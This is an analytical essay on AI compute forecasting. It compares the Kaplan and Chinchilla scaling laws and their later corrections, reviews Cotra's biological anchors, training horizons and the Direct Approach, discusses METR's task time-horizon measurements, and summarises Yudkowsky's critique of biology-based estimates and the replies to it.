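Under Kaplan's scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest ordinary language model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers had trained it on slightly less text.

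Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere). That amount grows as the 0.74 power of model size. Their rule for the most efficient training adds text more slowly than this, so the two rules conflict. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expected their law to fail at or before about 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Every compute requirement that forecasters have proposed is far above that point.

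Cotra gave Kaplan's team feedback on their paper and finished her own report six months later. She based her data rule on a review of theory and experiments. Its exponent is 0.8, which is close to Kaplan's 0.74 for avoiding overfitting and far from his 0.37 (0.27 / 0.73) for the most efficient training. Her rule therefore requires much more data for a large model than developers were using at the time.

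### Equal growth in size and text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted the formula that the Direct Approach uses. The best model size grew as the 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 power of compute, respectively. The first two methods imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

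Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, since Hoffmann and colleagues had no other runs near that scale. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, which would make the ideal ratio higher.

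### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two scaling laws to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so short runs ended while the rate was still high, and their loss was worse than it could have been.

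Later work found that this mattered little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points instead to Kaplan's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into numbers the network can process. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but half of one with about 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's law to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

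Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's experiments and corrected one feature at a time, using over 900 training runs in all. They started from Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. On one collection of web text, the exponent changed like this:

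| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned to each model size, with no gradual lowering | 0.50 |

The warm-up is an initial period of training in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the optimal total for some of the small models. Those models needed extra text to get through it, so small models seemed to need more text than they did.

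The papers differ on how much of the gap comes from how parameters were counted, partly because they start from different versions of Kaplan's exponent. They agree that Chinchilla's rule is better and that Kaplan's error came from features of small models that fade as models grow. Kaplan's law fitted its own data very well, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that a scaling law can be extrapolated.

The two laws also differ in whether loss has a floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss couldn't fall to zero, but they saw no levelling off in their data and left the floor out. Pearce and Song show that a curve without a floor fits well over that range. It fails badly at much larger amounts of compute. At 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP, the ceiling in the default Direct Approach case, Kaplan's formula gives a loss of less than half a nat, while Hoffmann's floor alone is 1.69 nats. The Direct Approach depends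 on how far the loss is above the floor, so it could not have used Kaplan's law.

### Errors in Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann's third method had problems of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original training runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

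| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α, exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β, exponent for text | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the loss due to limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the program that searched for the best coefficients stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper's margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

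With the correction, Hoffmann's three methods agree. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a training run the size of Chinchilla's, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. The replication therefore supports the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter but undermines forecasts that use the original formula.

### Why the revision moves estimates in opposite directions

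The effect of the new law depends on what a forecaster holds fixed. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the size Cotra bases on the brain, the rules give very different amounts of data. The last column treats each data point as one token, as in an ordinary language model.

| Rule | Data points | Per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, most efficient training | 2 × 10^12 | 0.006 | 3 × 10^27 |
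| Kaplan, avoiding overfitting | 3 × 10^14 | 0.9 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Cotra | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Chinchilla's formula, corrected | 4 × 10^15 | 12 | 7 × 10^30 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 6 × 10^15 | 20 | 10^31 |
| Chinchilla's formula, as printed | 2 × 10^17 | 660 | 3.5 × 10^32 |

If the model's size is based on the brain, replacing Cotra's rule with 20 data points per parameter increases the data about ninefold. The horizon and the compute per second of experience stay the same, so the three network anchors rise by about one order of magnitude. The medium-horizon median, for example, rises from 3 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. The genome anchor falls by about 30%, because the new rule requires less data than hers for models with fewer than about four billion parameters. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the rule. If each network anchor has a spread of three or four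 orders of magnitude, the combined median rises from 10^35 to about 6 × 10^35 FLOP.

If the target loss is fixed instead, better allocation can only reduce the compute needed. By the corrected formula, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters trained in the way Kaplan's law treats as most efficient would reach a reducible loss of about 0.07 nats. A model with 7 × 10^11 parameters trained on 1.2 × 10^13 tokens would reach the same loss with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth as much compute. Cotra's rule is much closer to the optimum. A developer could match its implied loss of about 0.012 nats with a model a third as large and twice as much text, but would save only about a quarter of the compute.

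So it isn't obvious that her estimate should rise. Training on nine times as much data makes a model of the same size better, lowering its reducible loss from 0.012 to 0.008 nats. It is reasonable to add the order of magnitude if a brain-sized model has to be well trained to be transformative, but if the model in her original calculation was good enough, the requirement should fall slightly. Researchers measured the ratio of 20 on tokens, and nobody has shown that it holds when each data point is a whole day's work.

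Kokotajlo's thought experiment fixes the amount of compute, so Chinchilla's law changes only what people could build with it. His GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters and is trained on one token per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 6 × 10^34 FLOP would train a model with about 2 × 10^16 parameters on 4 × 10^17 tokens. That model would take about a fifth as much compute to run, which would help with the enormous number of calls that his search over bureaucracies requires.

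### The default Direct Approach case, corrected

With the corrected coefficients, the compute formula becomes:

reducible loss ≈ 2,710 / C^0.178

The default case needs a reducible loss of about 0.0044 nats. Here is the calculation with each set of coefficients, using Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment for the central estimate:

| Coefficients | Ceiling (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Central estimate (FLOP) |
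|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, rounded | 1.2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 6 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 | 10^32 |
| Besiroglu, corrected | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^30 |

The ceiling falls by a factor of about 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, and rounding accounts for only a factor of two of that. Almost all the reduction comes from needing less text, because loss falls much faster with more text under the corrected formula. The best model is about half as large as before and needs about 1/200 as many tokens.

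A modest change in the coefficients has a large effect because the calculation extends so far beyond the data. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets, the old and new formulas predict almost the same total loss, 2.23 and 2.22 nats, but the old formula puts 0.54 nats of it above the floor and the new one only 0.40. Reducing that excess to 0.0044 nats takes another 13.6 orders of magnitude of compute by the old formula and 11.0 by the new one. The new formula's smaller starting excess explains about 0.8 of the 2.6 orders of magnitude difference, and its faster decline explains the other 1.8.

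The number of orders of magnitude of compute still needed is the logarithm of the required reduction in loss divided by the exponent. Because the exponent is small, a slight error in it has a large effect. Raising it from 0.178 to 0.188 would lower the ceiling by a factor of about four, but would change the predicted loss by only 0.006 nats for a run with ten times the compute of Hoffmann's largest fixed budget. Besiroglu and colleagues could read individual losses from the chart only to within about 0.01 nats, though using many runs averages out some of this error.

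The floor is even less certain relative to the precision the method needs. Its standard error in the corrected fit is 0.03 nats, about seven times the reducible loss in the default case. The corrected ceiling of 3 × 10^32 FLOP comes from a better fit to the same data, but it could still easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Scaling laws since the replication

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the advice to increase model size and training text together, but gives reasons to distrust long extrapolations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold despite sizeable errors in the inputs, although some systematic errors in counting parameters matter more. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change the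 conclusions significantly. Many papers also omit details needed to reproduce their results.

The choice of training runs also matters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits scaling laws to models that all have the same ratio of training text to model size, then tests them on models with other ratios. On average, Chinchilla's formula explains 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explains 50%.

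*Skaling* (2026) tests a hybrid that keeps Chinchilla's exponents but combines the effects of model size and training text in a way closer to Kaplan's. On one collection of runs, Chinchilla's formula has about three times as much error far outside the fitted range as inside it. The hybrid does much better than Chinchilla's formula at moderate distances outside that range, but hardly any better at the furthest distances, where forecasters want to use it.

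Developers also no longer aim for the optimum these laws describe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who train a smaller model on more text to cut running costs could therefore need more training compute for a transformative model than the Direct Approach calculates.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can depend on the quality of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly equal rates on two other datasets, one of them computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek showing that with better text, the best model is larger and trained on fewer tokens per parameter. This makes the ratio of 20 less reliable for Cotra's purposes, since a transformative model might learn from carefully chosen experience.

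A bigger gap is that Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on the same text twice. The corrected default case needs about 16,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. If developers had to repeat text to reach that amount, the formula would probably underestimate the compute, because models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

Neither law covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its actions or answers. Barnett and Besiroglu cite evidence that loss-like measures follow power laws there too, but the exponents for predicting text may not apply.

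### Which estimates use the new values

Epoch AI's Direct Approach page still uses Hoffmann's coefficients. Its list of updates ends in March 2024, the month before the replication appeared, although Barnett and Besiroglu worked on both the Direct Approach and the replication. Convergence Analysis put the replication's coefficients into the model. Barnett's own estimate of 10^32 FLOP also predates the replication, and he based it partly on the distribution that the new coefficients lower.

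Liu's calculation also uses Kaplan's constants. With Chinchilla's, his requirement falls from 4 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32, and the cost falls from 200 years of the world's economic output to less than one year's. That is still far beyond any company's budget, but it makes his argument that scaling up a GPT is hopeless much weaker.

Cotra's report keeps its 2020 data rule, which also affects Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP because that figure is based on Cotra's median. Applying both revisions would widen the gap between Cotra's median and the Direct Approach's central estimate from a factor of about 700 to about 300,000, before any conversion to a common baseline year. That conversion needs care because Chinchilla's allocation is itself one of the algorithmic improvements made between 2020 and 2023. Dividing Cotra's estimate by the gain over those years treats the discovery as reducing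 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, while the ninefold increase treats it as raising the compute needed to train a model of a given size.

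## Length of task against length of text

Cotra's formula and the Direct Approach each depend on a length. Cotra's formula uses the effective horizon, measured in seconds of experience, and the Direct Approach uses the amount of text a judge must read, measured in tokens. Each length is the most uncertain input to its method, although the slowdown factor in the Direct Approach is nearly as uncertain.

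### What ten times the length costs

Compute in Cotra's formula is proportional to the horizon, so ten times the horizon takes one order of magnitude more compute.

In the Direct Approach, text ten times longer requires a tenth of the reducible loss. With Hoffmann's exponents, this requires a model about 870 times larger (10^(1/0.34)) and about 3,700 times as much training text (10^(1/0.28)), multiplying compute by about 3.2 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, the increase is 5.6 orders of magnitude.

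| Length | Range | Effect on compute (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's horizon, full range | 1 second to 32 years | 9 |
| Cotra's horizon, middle 80% | 10 seconds to 1.6 years | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI's text length, middle 80% | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | 13.3 |

The second row uses the weights Cotra gives her three network anchors and is the fairer comparison with Epoch AI's 80% range. Text length varies only by a factor of 111, but that moves the ceiling from about 3 × 10^28 to 6 × 10^41 FLOP. The five-sevenths adjustment reduces this spread to 9.5 orders of magnitude.

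The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the length of text chosen as the target. If the model had to pass as an expert for one average paper (5,600 tokens) instead of nearly four, the ceiling in the worked case would fall from 1.2 × 10^35 to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It is hard to say why the standard should be four papers rather than one. By contrast, a fourfold error in Cotra's horizon would change her compute requirement only fourfold.

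The two methods also assume that models learn to do long tasks in different ways. The Direct Approach assumes feedback after every token, or about every fifth of a second at human reading speed, which is a shorter horizon than any in Cotra's range. Its model handles long texts by predicting each token more accurately. In Cotra's medium and long anchors, the model practises for hours or years before it gets feedback.

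### How long a text can pass as human

The experimental evidence on text comes from very short samples. In the online game that Liu used to estimate the slowdown factor, players had 20 seconds to write each message and could use at most 100 characters. Each side usually sent four or five messages. Epoch AI's median requirement is 400 to 700 times longer than the 30 to 50 tokens a player read.

Experts could check whether the formula is roughly right at lengths in between by reading a page or two of technical writing. Liu calculates that a judge with a slowdown of 10 would need about 170 tokens to recognise a model trained with GPT-4's compute. With Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53 and its stopping rule, the judge would need about 670 tokens. For the largest published training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same assumptions give 1,100 tokens, or a fifth of a paper.

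Liu also suggests treating peer review as a Turing test, and saying that artificial general intelligence has arrived when AI scientists' papers pass. Peer reviewers have the advantage of being experts who read whole papers, but they judge whether a paper is worth publishing, not whether a person wrote it. They might accept sound results in obviously mechanical prose, and they reject many papers by people. Even if AI papers passed as often as human ones, that would only show that reviewers needed more than one paper to tell them apart. Under the formula, going from one paper to four still takes another 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute.

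### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the claim that a single model would have to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person does to transform the economy, whether by replacing workers in a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns far less efficiently than people, and decades of use had not dramatically improved it.

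She therefore expected researchers to use that procedure for meta-learning, which means finding a model with its own, better way of learning. Telling which of two models learns better requires giving both time to learn something. Natural selection worked this way on animals, over generations that lasted months or years, so she takes months or years as a naive default for the horizon. She borrows only the length of a generation from evolution, not its total computation.

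Training of this kind might put many copies of a model in simulated worlds, where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years per episode. OpenAI tried something similar on a very small scale with a game of hide-and-seek, in which the players developed strategies nobody had taught them. Or a model could work on a theorem or a novel for subjective years, which would perhaps take a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result.

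### Ways to shorten it

Cotra also lists many ways to avoid long horizons. People can often tell which actions will be useful later, so a model can imitate people or learn from their immediate approval. She compares this to children doing homework because adults approve, long before it benefits them.

Researchers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned in roughly this way from its own searches. Some skills may transfer to longer tasks without this method. For example, a large model that learns to add numbers of increasing length would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to longer numbers.

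In other cases the delay adds little compute. A venture capitalist's investment may take years to succeed or fail, but the decision takes much less time, and a model would only have to run while making it. Cotra expects simulating what happens afterwards to take much less compute than running the model.

She thought fully exploiting these methods would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

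### When training mixes short and long lessons

Long lessons are cheap if a model needs very few of them. In one of Cotra's examples, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body, and gets a reward only if it then walks left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the body takes N lessons of one step each, and choosing the direction takes M lessons of 10,000 steps. The effective horizon is the average:

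(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With one long lesson for every 10,000 short ones, the average lesson is only about two steps long. OpenAI's system for Dota 2 may be a real example. It played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although games lasted about 20 minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Another of Cotra's examples has ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. If q is 0.8, the average timescale, or effective horizon, is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, which raises the compute about 150,000-fold. Even when the average is 15 minutes, more than half of it comes from data points that last 32 years, which are one in two million. A tiny share of very long data points can therefore account for most of the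 compute, and nobody knew in 2020 how many a transformative model would need. Cotra first leaned towards the view that long data points would account for most of it, but ended up very uncertain.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) lowered her estimates of both the horizon and the model size, mainly because she now thought the first transformative model would only need to automate most of the work in machine learning research. The resulting systems could then help to build an AI scientist, she reasoned. If building one would have taken people ten years, AI that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

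A model that writes code for AI research doesn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person because it can train on an enormous amount of existing code. That code also records much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

She had not seen much evidence that meta-learning itself took less compute than she had thought. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, such as translating English into French, but a bilingual person would grasp that pattern almost immediately. Stronger evidence would be a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

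She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds per data point, while a language model needs about one second. In her formula, that difference lowers the median from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The new anchor allows for reinforcement learning after the language training, as long as the reinforcement learning needs many orders of magnitude less data than the language training.

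*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years closer. The shorter horizon explains only part of the change, because she also revised her assumptions about spending and the price of computing. One commenter doubted the lower bar for transformative AI, arguing that AI research is often short of compute, which automated researchers would not provide.

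### How long a task AI can complete

Unlike Cotra's horizon, which describes training, METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate by task length. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

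METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using more long tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new results, estimates that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

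METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why these numbers don't apply to work in general. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. They need little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

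Horizons also depend on the reliability required. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons closer to hours or days. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research, and that the gap is growing.

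METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of models on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This has some bearing on the Direct Approach, because an expert who can see that a piece of research is useless doesn't need subtle statistical clues to tell it from good human work.

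### The compute cost of a longer task

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how time horizons grow with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and finds that the horizon grows as about the 0.45 power of compute. Making the horizon ten times longer therefore takes about 2.2 orders of magnitude more training compute.

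| What becomes ten times longer | Extra training compute (OOM) |
|---|---|
| Effective horizon, in Cotra's formula | 1 |
| METR's time horizon, same algorithms | 2.2 |
| Text length, corrected exponents | 5.6 |
| Text length, Hoffmann's exponents | 6.5 |

The result suggests that models can do longer tasks much sooner than they can pass as human over longer texts. That supports the objection that the Direct Approach sets a stricter standard than useful work requires. It also suggests that short-horizon training can produce ability at longer tasks, although each further tenfold increase in task length takes more compute than a tenfold increase in horizon length does in Cotra's formula.

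The evidence for 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute per tenfold increase in task length is thin. It comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. Their data also show some levelling off among the largest models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If the smaller models' horizons were mostly in the easy range, a tenfold increase at longer task lengths would require more than 2.2 orders of magnitude.

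### Do METR's results refute the longer anchors?

The median horizon in Cotra's medium anchor is 8.8 hours, and AI can now complete some tasks that take people longer than that. By Cotra's formula, training a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2 on data points of 8.8 hours each would take about 7 × 10^12 data points and 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than 100 times the largest published compute estimate for any training run. Developers almost certainly didn't train the models in METR's tests this way. They relied mostly on next-token prediction and added reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to do a task that takes hours without training mostly on data points that last hours.

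METR's long tasks are generally more than many short tasks in a row. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

But a task can be impossible to divide among several workers and still provide feedback every few minutes. A programmer who changes a line of code can run a test to see whether it helped. The whole job may take 16 hours, but a model can learn the skills it requires from much shorter lessons. This is what Cotra meant by composing short steps, so METR's results support her case for short horizons. They are weaker evidence about work without quick feedback, such as choosing a research direction. The failures in METR's November update suggest that models are still poor at that kind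 of work.

Human working time also overstates how much experience the model needs. METR finds that agents usually finish faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person 16 hours could therefore take a model far fewer than 16 subjective hours.

The long anchor is harder to test, because it rests on the idea that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. METR's tasks are self-contained and need little background, so a model can do well on them without getting better at a job over several months. The weak results on judgement tasks are consistent with the long anchor but don't confirm it, since the models may be too small or have had too little training on that kind of work.

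The results therefore justify putting much less weight on the medium anchor, at least if automating AI research is enough to be transformative. They justify a smaller reduction for the long anchor. Moving half the weight on these two anchors to the short one would lower Cotra's combined median from 10^35 to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, assuming each anchor has a spread of three or four orders of magnitude. Moving all of it would lower the median to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

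Even with these reductions, Cotra's estimate may have been right for 2020 algorithms, because the models METR tested in 2026 benefit from six years of work on shortening the horizon. If so, the shorter horizon is part of the algorithmic progress since 2020, and a forecast that adjusts for both separately would count some of that progress twice.

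## Biological analogy and measured trends as evidence

Cotra bases her anchors on the brain, a working example of intelligence, but she has to guess how a machine compares with it. Barnett and Besiroglu use measurements of machines instead, which leaves them to guess which measurement would mean a machine is transformative. Critics say these guesses are too weak to support any estimate of required compute.

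### Moravec's forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the retina performs, scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, based on a chart of computer speeds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that they reached it in 2008, but that nobody knew how to make a supercomputer think.

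Yudkowsky presents this as Moravec's failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Some readers of Moravec's book disagree. Moravec wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030, and he put human equivalence about 40 years away, in 2028. On either reading, a computer that matched his estimate of the brain's speed was not enough to produce human-level AI.

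One explanation is that Moravec counted the compute for running a mind and left out the compute for training it. Few people would have noticed the omission in 1988, when a typical AI program was a chess engine that needed little or no training. But his figure is too low even with training included. A brain running at 10^13 FLOP/s performs 10^22 FLOP in 32 years, and training GPT-3 took about 30 times as much.

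### Why Yudkowsky rejects the comparison

Moravec left out training, but Yudkowsky thinks he made a more basic mistake by overlooking that the compute needed to build a mind depends on how much people know about building minds. He argues that nobody can chart that knowledge or say how much compute each level of it would require. Biology shows only how much compute natural selection needed, using methods very different from an engineer's.

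He gives the example of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

The example shows that comparing a machine with the brain isn't necessarily useful just because both use the same resource. But for computation, unlike energy, researchers have measured how a network's performance improves as more is used in training. That is a reason to count operations, though not to expect a machine to need as many as the brain uses.

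Yudkowsky also thinks the anchors are too high. A neuron can take only about 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can take billions. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not always possible, so he is confident that a well-designed mind could use fewer operations than a brain. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. This is weaker support because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations a mind needs.

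For people who insist on using biology, he suggests two reference points, the computation of all evolution (which he puts at 10^43 operations) and that of a single brain. Someone with no understanding of minds might have to rerun evolution. Gradient descent has already lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of a single brain, and he expects better methods to lower it further.

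Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this argument himself, and he admits that his two criticisms need separating. If the anchors are uninformative, they can't also show that the true requirement is lower. He believes it is lower because of his own view of how AI research progresses.

### What the replies defend

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) points out that Cotra estimates when developers could afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, without assuming they will actually do so. By then, someone may have done so or found a cheaper way to build transformative AI. On this reading, her estimate is a soft upper bound, although she treats it as a central estimate because other simplifications might make it too low.

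Karnofsky also defends Moravec, whose forecast of 2010 to 2020 he finds impressive because most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. This may be fair to Moravec as a forecaster of dates, but it is little evidence for his compute estimate, because a very poor estimate can still produce a reasonable date. Yudkowsky's version of Moravec remarks that an error of three orders of magnitude would shift the date by only ten years.

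In *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. He extrapolates the size of ocean liners and gets 2052. His prediction is flawed because space travel depended on rockets, not on the size of ships.

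Alexander also gives Cotra's answer that compute and knowledge can substitute for each other, whereas making a ship larger doesn't bring it any closer to space. With enough compute, someone who understood nothing about minds could rerun evolution, or play Go by searching every possible game. Better understanding reduces the compute needed, and Cotra's model includes that as algorithmic progress.

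But that answer works only if algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed at a steady rate. Yudkowsky argues that the rate Cotra assumed, a halving every two to three years, has two implications, neither of which he believes. The first is that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with methods from before the transformer and about twice the compute. The second is that they could have played professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on language models, since the transformer's compute advantage was already well over twofold at a scale far below GPT-2's.

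In a discussion that Alexander reprints, Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm benefits from more compute within some range but gains little beyond it, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. Christiano's comparison of chess programs is consistent with this. A team with a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than 1,000-fold, but no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015.

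Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make compute a poor measure of progress, but Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that this hasn't happened so far.

### Can biology set an upper bound?

Vanessa Kosoy, whose comments Alexander also reprints, draws a more limited conclusion from Xu's picture. If researchers always find the best algorithm soon after they have the compute to use it, they will match the brain when they have as much compute as biology used, or with less if evolution didn't find the best algorithm. Biology then gives an upper bound on the compute needed, even though brains and machines work differently.

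The argument assumes that people can discover any algorithm evolution could use. Kosoy also doubts that performance rises smoothly with compute across very different algorithms.

Another difficulty is choosing which biological computation to count. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure for the brain's speed in 2008. The largest published training run used about 500 times the computation a brain performs by age 32, but it didn't produce transformative AI. Either researchers don't find the best algorithms quickly, or the count has to include what evolution built into the brain before birth. Counting all of evolution gives a bound of 10^41 FLOP, about a million times Cotra's median.

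The argument also doesn't defend most of Cotra's estimate. As Kosoy says, most of the weight is on the network anchors, which are estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with current algorithms. Biology never used that amount of computation. If current algorithms stop improving before they reach human level, matching the size of the brain won't help.

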